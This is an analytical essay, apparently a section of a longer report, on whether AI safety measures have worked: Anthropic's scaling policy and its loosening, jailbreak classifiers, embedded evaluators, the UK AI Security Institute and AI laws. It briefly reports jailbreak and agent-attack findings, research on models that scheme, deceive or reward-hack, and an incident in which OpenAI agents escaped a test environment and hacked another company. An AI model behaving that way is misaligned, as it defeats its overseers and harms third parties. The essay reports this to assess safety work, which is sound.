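Holden Karnofsky worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023. He later joined Anthropic and led the work on version 3.0 of its policy. The day it was released, he published a longer account in his own name, with much more about how the policy had changed people's work, sometimes for the worse.

Karnofsky's main example of success is resistance to jailbreaks, the techniques people use to get around a model's safeguards. He believes that without something very like the policy, Anthropic would not have reached its present level of resistance for the few dangerous uses that its strongest classifiers cover. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy called for robustness. Engineers then had to build them into products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers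 whose harmless requests had been blocked, and partners that offered the models on other platforms had to run the same classifiers. These people had different managers and priorities, and some disagreed about what was dangerous, but a public goal with one officer responsible for it kept them working towards the same result. Karnofsky calls this only a partial success because he is unsure that the result was worth the effort.

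Karnofsky thinks the policy's effect on security was mixed. It led Anthropic to expand its security work and focus on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run a copy. Much of the effort went into limiting how fast data could leave the company's systems. He thinks this was a good bet but worries that it drew attention away from many small, unglamorous improvements that would have helped against more kinds of attack.

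Staff also disagreed about whether the security standard had to stop a technically skilled employee with authorised access from stealing the weights. In May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders from the standard. A reviewer asking whether ASL-3 security met its aim would therefore have to choose between the aim before the amendment and the one after it.

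Karnofsky is most critical of the preparations for ASL-4 and ASL-5. People generally understood these levels to require protection from state-backed attackers, and company leaders thought models might well need it within two years. He saw no plausible way to achieve that in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it about as much. Staff could either try projects that were unlikely to succeed or make ordinary improvements and hope that models would not need the protection so soon. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have greatly damaged the company, so Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. He now believes that public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable.

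This is evidence that a safety policy did some harm, and it is the most valuable part of either account. Counting the safeguards Anthropic had built would not have revealed it.

### Whether the policy caused the changes

The February review does best on two of the four criteria, publication and use, because Anthropic published failures as well as successes and rewrote the policy in response.

Anthropic's review is weaker on whether the aim was written down beforehand. The company published its commitments in 2023, but its four-part theory of change is a "rough description" from 2026, without dates or measures. Karnofsky lists three goals instead of four and words them differently, which affects the grades. Anthropic looked for consensus that would lead other companies and governments to act, and found little. Karnofsky described the corresponding goal as common knowledge about risks and possible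 safeguards, and saw some success. Both judgements may be correct, but a precise aim written in 2023 would have left less room to choose between them.

Anthropic's review covers outcomes in the form of changes in what companies do, such as new classifiers and the frameworks adopted by rival companies. Anthropic did not estimate how many dangerous requests the classifiers had stopped that would otherwise have succeeded, or how much the risk of an attack had fallen.

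The best evidence on whether Anthropic would have acted the same way without the policy is Karnofsky's account of its internal decisions. He recalls many discussions about weakening a safeguard in which someone pointed out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in its next public report. This is a specific mechanism that company records could confirm. But he is one witness, with some responsibility for the policy, and a company whose staff already worried about biological weapons might have built classifiers anyway. If the policy made the difference, resistance to jailbreaks should have improved more for chemical and biological weapons than for dangerous uses the policy did not cover. Even a large gap could have another explanation, since Anthropic may have put those weapons in the policy because it already cared about them most.

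Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies with similar frameworks and write that many modelled theirs on Anthropic's. The order of events is consistent with that influence, but rivals might have adopted frameworks without Anthropic's example. METR and Karnofsky were promoting the idea for AI developers in general, so rivals could have taken it from them. Governments were also collecting voluntary safety commitments from developers, including at the White House and at an international summit in Seoul. More recent adopters may be obeying the new laws. The most plausible claim is that Anthropic led rivals to adopt frameworks sooner, just as Manifund's early grant to Timaeus most plausibly sped up something rather than made it possible.

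Companies' safety frameworks vary in substance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. The scores cover only what the documents contain, so they don't show whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind has ever checked what its own framework achieved.

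### Reviewing a commitment while loosening it

Version 3.0 relaxed some of the commitments it reviewed. The old policy had implied that Anthropic would pause development if it could not keep risks acceptable, and the new one dropped this. Security strong enough to resist state-backed thieves became a recommendation for the whole industry instead of something Anthropic would do alone. The ASL-3 safeguards stayed in place. Williams and Freund found a footnote in the old policy that already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones.

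A company that wants to relax a rule has a motive to find that the rule failed. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025, a year before the review appeared, so the review cannot have persuaded him. The company also attributes most of the failures to external causes, such as immature testing methods and an unfavourable political climate. But justifying a looser policy did not require admitting that the old one had put pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments. Karnofsky also acknowledged that he had helped shape the original approach and that parts of it were mistaken. His account deserves weight because he saw the policy at work, but someone who designed neither version should judge whether the benefits of loosening it outweigh the costs.

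Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, were at first rather negative about the change. They worried that without the pause commitment, Anthropic would damage its reputation less by releasing a model with inadequate safeguards. Some people had understood the commitment as binding and now trusted the company less. Other developers might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting Anthropic's new reporting. Under that reporting, Anthropic also sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Williams and Freund became more positive after studying the policy, particularly because they thought the new reporting would make Anthropic more transparent. On balance, they also preferred honesty about constraints to a promise the company would not keep.

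The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher, concluding in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic now had almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. He objected that the company promises to make a good argument for safety but decides for itself what counts as a good argument.

Karnofsky replies that treating every loosened commitment as a betrayal discourages learning. If companies expect to be punished for revising a policy, they will be afraid to admit mistakes and will promise less initially. He would have argued for a far less ambitious first policy if he had known how people would react to changes. He wants critics to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that loosening is bad.

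That is a good answer to anyone who thinks a safety policy should never become less strict. It is less convincing to people who relied on the pause commitment, because such a promise is only useful if it is hard to withdraw when keeping it becomes difficult. Anthropic could have reduced the conflict in 2023 by stating what evidence would justify relaxing a commitment and giving someone else a say in whether that evidence existed. It moved a little in that direction in April 2026, when version 3.2 of its policy allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

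### Grades for the Frontier Safety Roadmap

The new policy also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals with target dates. Anthropic promised to grade its progress openly, and it has done so. Anthropic (2026) keeps a dated log of changes on the roadmap's page. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the original wording of goals that the company has completed, changed or dropped, which lets readers compare each grade with the original goal.

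| Goal | Target date | Anthropic's grade | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start ambitious security research | 1 April 2026 | Completed | Chose and began two projects |
| Finish the first stage of both projects | 30 September 2026 | Broadly achieved | Moved one deadline from May; gave physical security little attention |
| Report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Completed | Finished on 29 March; later decided against a follow-up goal |
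| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Completed | Recorded on 8 July; set two new policy goals in October |
| Check training and models against Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired | Did less adversarial testing than intended |
| Build better internal red-teaming | 1 January 2027 | Completed early | Matched or beat outsiders in every comparison |

The log includes delays and omissions, and is more useful to outsiders than a list of achievements would be. But most of the goals concern outputs, such as a report on how long to keep customers' data. That report can help to detect misuse only if the company changes its practice afterwards. Anthropic did begin a major data retention project based partly on the report, which is some evidence that it was used.

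Some grades also leave room for interpretation. One security project was planned to simulate both physical protections and isolated computer networks. Anthropic mostly built and tested the computing side, but said it had broadly achieved the substantive parts. It stated its confidence in advance using words such as "high" and "moderate", so nobody can calculate a Brier score for its forecasts, as Prieto did for Open Philanthropy's.

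The retired goal was to introduce a new oversight process that would check samples of Anthropic's training data for serious conflicts with Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic explains how its model Claude should behave. Anthropic ran the process and found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. It stopped running the process routinely, and it also found nothing when it recently repeated the process on another sample.

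This minor episode is a better retrospective evaluation than the review of the whole policy. Anthropic had stated the purpose beforehand, compared the new check with what existing checks caught, published the disappointing result and acted on it. It is still unclear whether the check could have found a problem. Staff could test that by planting known violations in a sample and counting how many the check flags.

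### Safeguards that researchers can test directly

A company has only one safety policy at a time, but it can copy a model as many times as it likes. Researchers can train one copy with a new safety method, leave another without it, and give both the same test. The copies start out identical, so there is no selection effect. This solves the counterfactual problem found in every review of a fellowship or policy, though researchers still have to choose a good measure of success.

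*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026), a study of alignment training on older Claude models, shows how a single test can mislead. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut the model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the score, but the improvement did not appear in separate audits. If the researchers had relied on the test alone, they could have mistaken a narrow change for a general one.

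Outsiders can do this kind of work too. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive the people who oversee them, has stress-tested OpenAI's anti-scheming training, which is meant to keep models from secretly pursuing their own aims. The organization's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists this work among Apollo's earlier joint projects with OpenAI.

Anthropic's red-teaming goal falls between a policy and an experiment. Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find weaknesses. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it wanted an internal method at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for successful jailbreaks. It then built an automated system and compared it with human submissions on eight questions for each of three generations of classifiers. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took 24 to 48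 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months.

The 24 comparisons are not independent, since they reuse the same eight questions. But with only one tie, the system must have come out ahead overall on all eight. If it and the best human had been equally likely to lead on each question, that would happen by chance only once in 2⁸, or 256, trials. The result is therefore convincing for the questions Anthropic used, but these concerned biological weapons, and the original goal also mentioned chemical weapons. Finding more jailbreaks reduces risk only if staff fix the weaknesses before an attacker exploits them, so the next step is to measure whether they do.

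### Outside reviewers inside the companies

Independent reviewers could address the complaint that Anthropic grades its own work. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a six-person team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant, because some information would help attackers or was commercially sensitive. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the evaluators can publish their conclusions without a company veto. However, Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

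A company can redact much of the evidence in a review even when the reviewers keep control of their conclusions. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up their work. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk and to disclose whether its findings depended on what Anthropic had removed. Readers know that important evidence is missing, but they can't check METR's reasoning against it.

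METR also reviewed a past judgement by Anthropic, from a risk report published in August 2026. Anthropic's new policy requires such reports regularly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. But METR thought those models could plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It published this partial disagreement under the company's redaction rules, which is good evidence that the arrangement allows criticism. However, METR was reviewing an estimate of risk and did not set out to measure what any safeguard or policy had achieved.

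OpenAI followed in November with a pilot involving Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the methods used to control them. It negotiated the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so it can at least tell readers what it could not examine.

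OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the pilot fell short of the promise, but he welcomed the choice of assessors and was glad OpenAI had started at all.

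Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has the assignment closest to reviewing an existing safety programme. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well. The staff could find that tests OpenAI relies on miss the behaviour they are meant to catch. To learn what the tests have achieved, they would also need to check whether past results affected decisions about training or release.

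Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires an outside review about once a year, which covers procedural compliance, "not substantive outcomes". Anthropic could widen the review to cover what the policy has changed, but METR would be an awkward choice of reviewer because it helped invent responsible scaling policies.

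## Government AI institutes and laws: activity counts and measured effects

Government institutes face checks that companies and private funders can avoid. They spend public money, ministers answer for them in parliament, and state auditors can examine them. The UK AI Security Institute is a good test case because it publishes reviews of its own work and its parent department had written rules for evaluating what the department funded. The institute opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and changed its name in February 2025.

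### What the institute counts

After the first year, the institute's director and chief technology officer, Ilott and Leung, in *Our First Year*, reported tests on 16 models. The total had passed 30 by the time of *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), in which a new director listed ten achievements. The main items in the two reviews sort as follows:

| What the institute reported | Level | What would show a further effect |
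|---|---|---|
| Tested 16 models in its first year and more than 30 by the end of 2025 | Output | A developer changed a model or its release because of the results |
| Released Inspect, free software for running model tests, which governments, companies and academics use | Output; its use by others is an outcome | Users run better tests than they would have with other tools |
| Ran research funding programmes that drew thousands of proposals | Output | Developers or officials act on the findings |
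| Found dozens of vulnerabilities in biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic | Output | Fixes that survive a second attack |
| Found 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents with the security company Gray Swan | Output | Agents that resist the same attacks later |
| Ran exercises and briefings for officials | Output | A quicker or better response to a real crisis |
| Secured safety commitments from 16 companies at the 2024 Seoul summit | Early outcome | Companies do things they would not otherwise have done |

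The list contains no impacts. Inspect comes closest to a demonstrated outcome because people outside the institute chose to use it, but they might have done nearly as well with another tool.

The figure of 62,000 counts successful attacks in a public contest where people tried to make AI agents break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts, of which a little over 60,000 succeeded. Many of the successful attacks must have used the same tricks, so a developer couldn't treat them as 62,000 separate flaws to fix.

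The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes a more promising measurement. Testers compared two models released six months apart and found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them for certain kinds of malicious request. If the institute's advice to developers caused even part of that improvement, it would be a larger achievement than anything in the table. But this is a before-and-after comparison of two models, and developers had their own reasons to strengthen their safeguards. Karnofsky credited Anthropic's policy with much of that company's progress against jailbreaks, so an evaluator would have to avoid crediting the same gains to both the policy and the institute. The testers also found vulnerabilities in every system they examined.

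### Cases where testing changed a safeguard

To show that the institute had improved a safeguard, an evaluator would need the institute's dated report to the developer, the developer's records of what its staff already knew, the fix, and a retest. Nobody has published all four, but two companies have published some of them.

In September 2025, OpenAI described its work with the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. In some circumstances, an attacker could have used them to take over the systems the agent could reach and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them. The UK team sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports on safeguards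 against biological misuse, and some of the reports led to engineering fixes.

Anthropic published a similar account that month. The weaknesses the government testers had found included a universal jailbreak, a method that works for many different harmful requests. Anthropic considered it serious enough to restructure part of its safeguards rather than only block that method.

These are real outcomes, and the ChatGPT Agent case contains some evidence about what would have happened without CAISI. If OpenAI's engineers had already known about a serious flaw they could fix in a day, they would probably have fixed it. It is much harder to say how long the flaw would otherwise have survived, since another tester might have found it the next week. The companies also chose which cases to describe. They gain from being seen to cooperate with governments, but admitting to serious flaws can also hurt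 them, which makes the accounts more believable.

There is less evidence that testing has changed a release. In its *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the government claimed that the institute's work strengthens safeguards in real systems and helps companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions". The OpenAI and Anthropic cases support the first claim. To support the second, an evaluator would need to find a release that a developer delayed, restricted or cancelled partly because of test results. Ilott and Leung explained that the institute never endorses a model as safe and cannot publish all its results because many are sensitive. Both policies are reasonable, but they make it hard for outsiders to connect a test to a decision.

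In September 2026 the institute lost its early access to new models for 17 days. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Comparing models released during the gap with those released just before and after it would be a weak test of the institute's effect, because there would be too few models and the American agencies would have tested them anyway.

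Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the institute "highly effective". They cite its parent department's annual report for the vulnerabilities it found and the institute's own blog for the spread of its tools. Because they rely on these sources, their judgement is not independent evidence of the institute's effectiveness, though it may well be right.

CAISI has an even thinner record of measured effects. Its best-known publications, such as its 2025 comparison of American models with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, report the results of model tests and contain nothing about what CAISI's work has changed.

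### Cases where the institute's advice reached ministers

Ministers' use of the institute's test results is easier to document because ministers speak in public. In *Artificial intelligence update*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told Parliament in September that the length of cyber tasks leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. That figure came from the institute's testing. He used it to introduce the government's response to a series of incidents with AI agents, including one involving the institute, which it had reported itself.

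On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham answered MPs' questions about AI and read aloud from a letter that the institute's directors had sent him the day before. The directors warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. Burnham published the letter the same afternoon and set out new principles for AI safety.

Liam Byrne (2026) pointed out in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* that a report from the committee he chairs had contained many of the principles a fortnight earlier, so the letter may not have produced them. The letter may have changed the prime minister's mind, or given him an authoritative source for a decision he had already made. Drafts of his remarks from before 29 November would help to show which.

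*Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the institute's founding document, sets a more demanding standard. In it, the government planned first to understand the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, then to use that understanding to inform its regulatory framework. A year later, Ilott and Leung described the government's plan to give the institute a basis in law as a critical step. In November 2026 the UK still had no legislation for the safety of frontier AI, and the institute still depended on developers' cooperation. Ministers and Parliament decide whether to legislate, so the lack of legislation is a poor measure of the institute's competence. But the theory of change has so far stalled at its second step, informing regulation, whatever the quality of the tests.

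### The department's rules for evaluation

Until July 2026 the institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In the evaluation strategy it adopted in February 2025, DSIT committed to listing all its evaluations on the government's Evaluation Registry and publishing their findings promptly. For any programme above £40 million that needed approval from its Investment Committee, it also planned to require a steering group to provide outside challenge to the evaluation. After a large or complex evaluation by an outside contractor, staff would have three months to review how the evaluation had gone.

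The AI Security Institute puts its funding at £66 million a year. DSIT's guideline of spending roughly 1 to 10% of a programme's budget on evaluation would justify between £660,000 and £6.6 million a year. Even the lower figure would pay for several people to follow up vulnerability reports full-time. In its 2025–26 annual report, DSIT (2026) put total continued investment in the institute at £240 million, six times the threshold for a steering group if the institute counts as a single programme.

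DSIT's strategy names three difficulties (missing counterfactuals, slow results and indirect effects), which affect some of the institute's work much more than the rest. All three apply to research grants. Advice to ministers has indirect effects, and with only one government to advise, there is no comparison case. Vulnerability reports are much easier to evaluate, because a developer can fix a flaw within days, a tester can repeat the attack, and the developer's records should show whether its own staff had already noticed the flaw.

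The institute could also create a comparison group. Suppose its testers find 40 moderately severe flaws in a model. They could report 20 chosen at random immediately, hold back the other 20 for two weeks, and then count how many in each group the developer had fixed. If the developer had fixed 16 of the reported flaws and 4 of the others, the reports would have led to about 12 extra fixes in those two weeks. Serious flaws would have to be reported immediately and left out of the experiment. The institute and a willing developer already have everything they need to do this.

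### What the public accounts contain

DSIT's 2025–26 annual report covers the institute under an outcome called "technology you can trust". It again lists outputs and growth as achievements: more than 30 models tested, a first trends report, access agreements with the major developers, and over 100 technical staff. The department tracked the outcome with a single indicator, the share of adults who had recently experienced potentially harmful content or behaviour online. This share was 66% in mid-2025, down from 68% a year earlier, but the institute's effect on AI risk could change substantially without affecting this figure.

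The National Audit Office (NAO), which examines public spending for Parliament, has paid the institute little attention. The AI page of the NAO's *Department for Science, Innovation & Technology 2024-25* (2025) mostly covers how government uses AI, and mentions the institute only as a body that should get guaranteed computing power. None of the three studies the NAO planned to publish over the following six months was about the institute.

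In 2024 the NAO examined the UK Space Agency, which, like the AI Security Institute, is under DSIT. It found that the department had not made clear what the agency was supposed to deliver or by when, and that the agency lacked sufficient arrangements for planning, monitoring and evaluation. The NAO could check the AI Security Institute for the same problems without seeing any secret test results.

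There appears to be no published evaluation of what the institute has achieved. DSIT could have begun one that neither an annual report nor an auditor's overview mentions. The Evaluation Registry is the place to check, since it should list even an unfinished evaluation of the institute.

A different department is now responsible for any such evaluation. On 22 July 2026 the prime minister announced the break-up of DSIT, and the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) assigned the institute to the Cabinet Office. Reorganisations like this cause a problem for evaluation. DSIT made the promises in the 2025 strategy, and the officials responsible for them may now work in several different departments, though the *Magenta Book* still applies across government.

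### The review of the Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's publicly funded national institute for AI and data science, has had a much harder examination. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funding agency, carried out an independent midterm review of the institute. According to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, the panel found clear evidence of scientific excellence but judged that strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory".

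The panel wanted a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence. It also recommended clearer priorities and governance, the return of external scientific advice, and closer work with the institute's main stakeholders. It asked the institute and the research council that funds it to agree on a framework for measuring value for money, which suggests that they had lacked an adequate one. UKRI promised to help the incoming chief executive draw up a plan and success factors by September 2026, and to have the plan independently assessed.

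The reviewers were independent of the Turing, though UKRI, as a funder, has an interest in showing that it spends money well. They asked about the institute's focus, performance and strategic contribution, which went beyond a compliance audit, but they did not estimate what British AI research would have looked like without the institute. The review shows that a public body can assess a technical AI institute, publish an unfavourable judgement and attach deadlines to it. The AI Security Institute handles more secrets than the Turing, but a panel with security clearance could read the test reports and publish its general conclusions.

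### Parliament in autumn 2026

MPs took a close interest in AI safety that autumn, mostly in what the government should do next. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister after OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. In the letter, published as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked how the government assessed the incident and whether voluntary commitments from developers were still sufficient. Her second question was partly about how well the existing approach had worked.

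Three days later, Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to the institute's director that a request to meet had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute then offered a date that fell during a recess. Its representatives gave evidence on 13 October, after former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic and current staff from four developers had testified. According to Byrne, senior officials admitted that the government had not decided how or when to act.

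The main product of this scrutiny is the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. The committee identified ten gaps in the UK's AI safety framework. Nearly all are missing powers, duties or protections, such as a legal right of access to models, mandatory incident reporting, a power to stop a model's deployment, and whistleblower protection. The committee called the institute's work "invaluable" and wanted to protect the institute's access to talent, but it set out to propose new powers, not to measure what three years of testing had achieved.

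A committee that believes dangerous models will arrive within months has good reason to deal with missing powers before it reviews past results. But past results also affect which powers are worth having. A right of access matters more than a power to compel fixes if developers have fixed nearly every flaw the institute reported, but the reverse might be true if they have ignored a third of the reports. The institute must have a record of how many reported flaws developers fixed.

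The committee may still ask for retrospective evaluation. In *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), it announced a long-term inquiry and promised to track recommendations and commitments, return to unanswered questions, and assess changes in policy and business practice. That would be closer to such an evaluation than anything in its November report.

### Promises made at summits

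In its reviews, the institute also claims credit for international agreements, and outsiders have checked some of these. At the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test models before release. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the Commons science committee found in 2024 that the institute had been unable to get access to some developers' models, contrary to that agreement. The committee called on the next government to name any developers that had refused.

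In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models, and to publish safety frameworks explaining how. A company can keep the second promise by publishing a weak framework, and several seem to have done so, judging by the median score of 18% for 12 such frameworks. People can also disagree about whether a company has kept its promises. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments because it had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March without publishing full details of its safety testing. Google said it was honouring the commitments.

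The most systematic check covers older promises, which companies made to the White House in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues broke eight commitments into specific criteria and scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was a little over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that protects its weights well but keeps the details secret would also score zero, so the method works better for promises about openness than about security.

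Tracking of this kind shows whether companies did what they promised, but not whether they did it because of the promise. A company might have published a framework without promising to, as Anthropic did eight months before the Seoul summit.

### Review clauses in law

Legislators can require an evaluation before anyone knows whether it will be welcome. Article 112 of the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, does this. The European Commission must consider every year whether to change the lists of prohibited and high-risk uses of AI. By August 2028 it must examine how well the supervision system is working, including the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees general-purpose models. It must also report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that, and assess enforcement by August 2031.

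A fixed reporting date is valuable because officials can't wait for a convenient moment. The required contents are less reassuring because they are mostly inputs and outputs. Article 112 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to pay particular attention to the resources of national authorities, the penalties they have imposed, the technical standards adopted, and the number of companies entering the market. The Commission could report fully on all four without estimating whether the Act had prevented any harm.

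In November 2025, well before the Act's first full evaluation, the Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. The main reason was that the technical standards companies needed were late. This was a sensible use of monitoring, since a rule is unlikely to work if companies don't know how to follow it. But the requirements had not yet applied to anyone, so the Commission had no evidence of their effects. Each postponement also leaves less experience to draw on for the 2029 report.

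### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the few AI rules whose results outsiders have counted. Since July 2023, the city has enforced a ban on using an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

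The auditor calculates impact ratios, which compare how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The law does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. The theory is that publicity will lead employers to fix or drop biased tools to avoid embarrassment, lawsuits or the loss of good applicants.

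Lucas Wright and colleagues tested the first step of that theory in *Null Compliance* (2024). Their 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant might, and found 18 audit reports (4.6%) and 13 notices to candidates (3.3%). The remaining employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or exempt, a situation the paper calls "null compliance".

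The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of the law and, in December 2025, reported that the city's consumer and worker protection department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. The department relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline did not reach the right place. City officials had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

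Together these studies come close to evaluating the law's first step. The statute stated the aim, the researchers gathered their own data, and the state auditors repeated the city's work instead of relying on its totals. Neither study had a comparison group, but hardly any employers published such audits before the law required them, so the law probably caused most of the 18 reports.

Neither study measured whether hiring became fairer. A researcher could check by comparing the same tools' impact ratios from one annual audit to the next. Few audits have been published, so the sample would be small. It would also be skewed, because employers with embarrassing ratios have the strongest reason to decide that their tools fall outside the law.

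## Incentives against looking back

An employer in New York can avoid publishing an embarrassing impact ratio by deciding that the law doesn't cover its hiring tool. Social scientists described similar behaviour in public agencies more than 50 years ago, finding that officials could have good reasons of their own not to learn how their programmes had turned out.

### Why organisations avoid finding out

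In the 1960s the US government launched many social programmes, and some of the laws behind them required evaluation. Campbell argued in *Reforms as Experiments* (1969) that most such programmes still ended without an interpretable evaluation, and that political risk was often enough to explain why.

The psychologist Campbell argued that advocates win support for reforms by presenting them as certain to work. Large improvements are hard to achieve with the means available, so the results will probably fall short of the promise. Officials who have committed themselves to a reform in advance, whom Campbell called trapped administrators, cannot risk hearing that it fell short. They prefer evaluations whose results they can control, especially when the results will be published. The lack of a comparison group gives them more control, and Campbell wrote that there is "safety under the cloak of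 ignorance". They also know that critics could use the records kept for evaluation to attack how efficiently or honestly they run their programs.

He offered these officials mock advice on how to get a favourable result. One reliable way is to collect testimonials, which will be warmer if people sign their names, answer the programme directly and expect it to influence their future. The alumni testimony that MATS quotes about Apollo Research came from a named person answering MATS's own survey. It may well be accurate, but Campbell's point is that it would probably sound much the same if it weren't. He also suggested giving the treatment to the most able people and comparing them with everyone else, as the invented fellowship would if its director compared the fellows with all rejected applicants.

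His serious proposal was that officials should commit to solving a problem rather than to a particular solution. They would announce that they were trying policy A and would switch to policy B if nothing had improved after five years. A bad result would then not threaten their jobs. He also wanted researchers to evaluate policies rather than individual administrators, because people who feel threatened by a measurement will sabotage it.

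The political scientist Wildavsky argued in *The Self-Evaluating Organization* (1979, first published 1972) that evaluation conflicts with organisation itself. Evaluators must be willing to change a programme or even its objectives, but organisations build up staff, routines and clients around their existing programmes. He started out thinking it was bad that organisations didn't evaluate themselves and "ended up wondering why they ever do it". A separate evaluation unit doesn't remove the conflict, because its staff propose changes and people lower down bear the burden. He still thought a little more evaluation would be better than a little less.

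Three decades later, *Towards the self evaluating organization* (Boyne, Gould-Williams and colleagues, 2004) reported the first statistical test of his argument. Six factors drawn from the essay accounted for 46% of the variation in how much public organisations evaluated themselves. They did so more when leaders supported evaluation and employees were involved, and less when many sub-units were evaluating at once. These are correlations, and leaders may speak up for evaluation because it is already routine. But the results suggest that resistance to self-evaluation varies considerably between organisations.

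### Pritchett's model

Campbell's administrators are protecting their jobs, but *It pays to be ignorant* (Pritchett, 2002) shows that people who care only about their cause can have the same reason to avoid evidence. Pritchett, an economist who had worked at the World Bank, modelled an advocate who wants a programme to receive as much money as possible and has to win over three groups. Core supporters need little convincing. The middle group, roughly the general public, will pay if the programme seems effective enough. Sceptics set a high standard and accept only rigorous studies.

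The advocate can pay for a rigorous study or spend the money on a small pilot and publicise it. The invented fellowship shows how the choice works. It puts 45 people into safety jobs for £1.8 million, or 25 per £1 million, but adds only 9, or 5 per £1 million. Suppose the director can publicise the first figure, and that the three groups behave as follows (these numbers are invented too):

| Group | Will give | Added people per £1 million it requires | Evidence it accepts |
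|---|---|---|---|
| Core supporters | £1 million | 2 | Their own conviction |
| Middle group | £4 million | 10 | Publicity, unless a rigorous study contradicts it |
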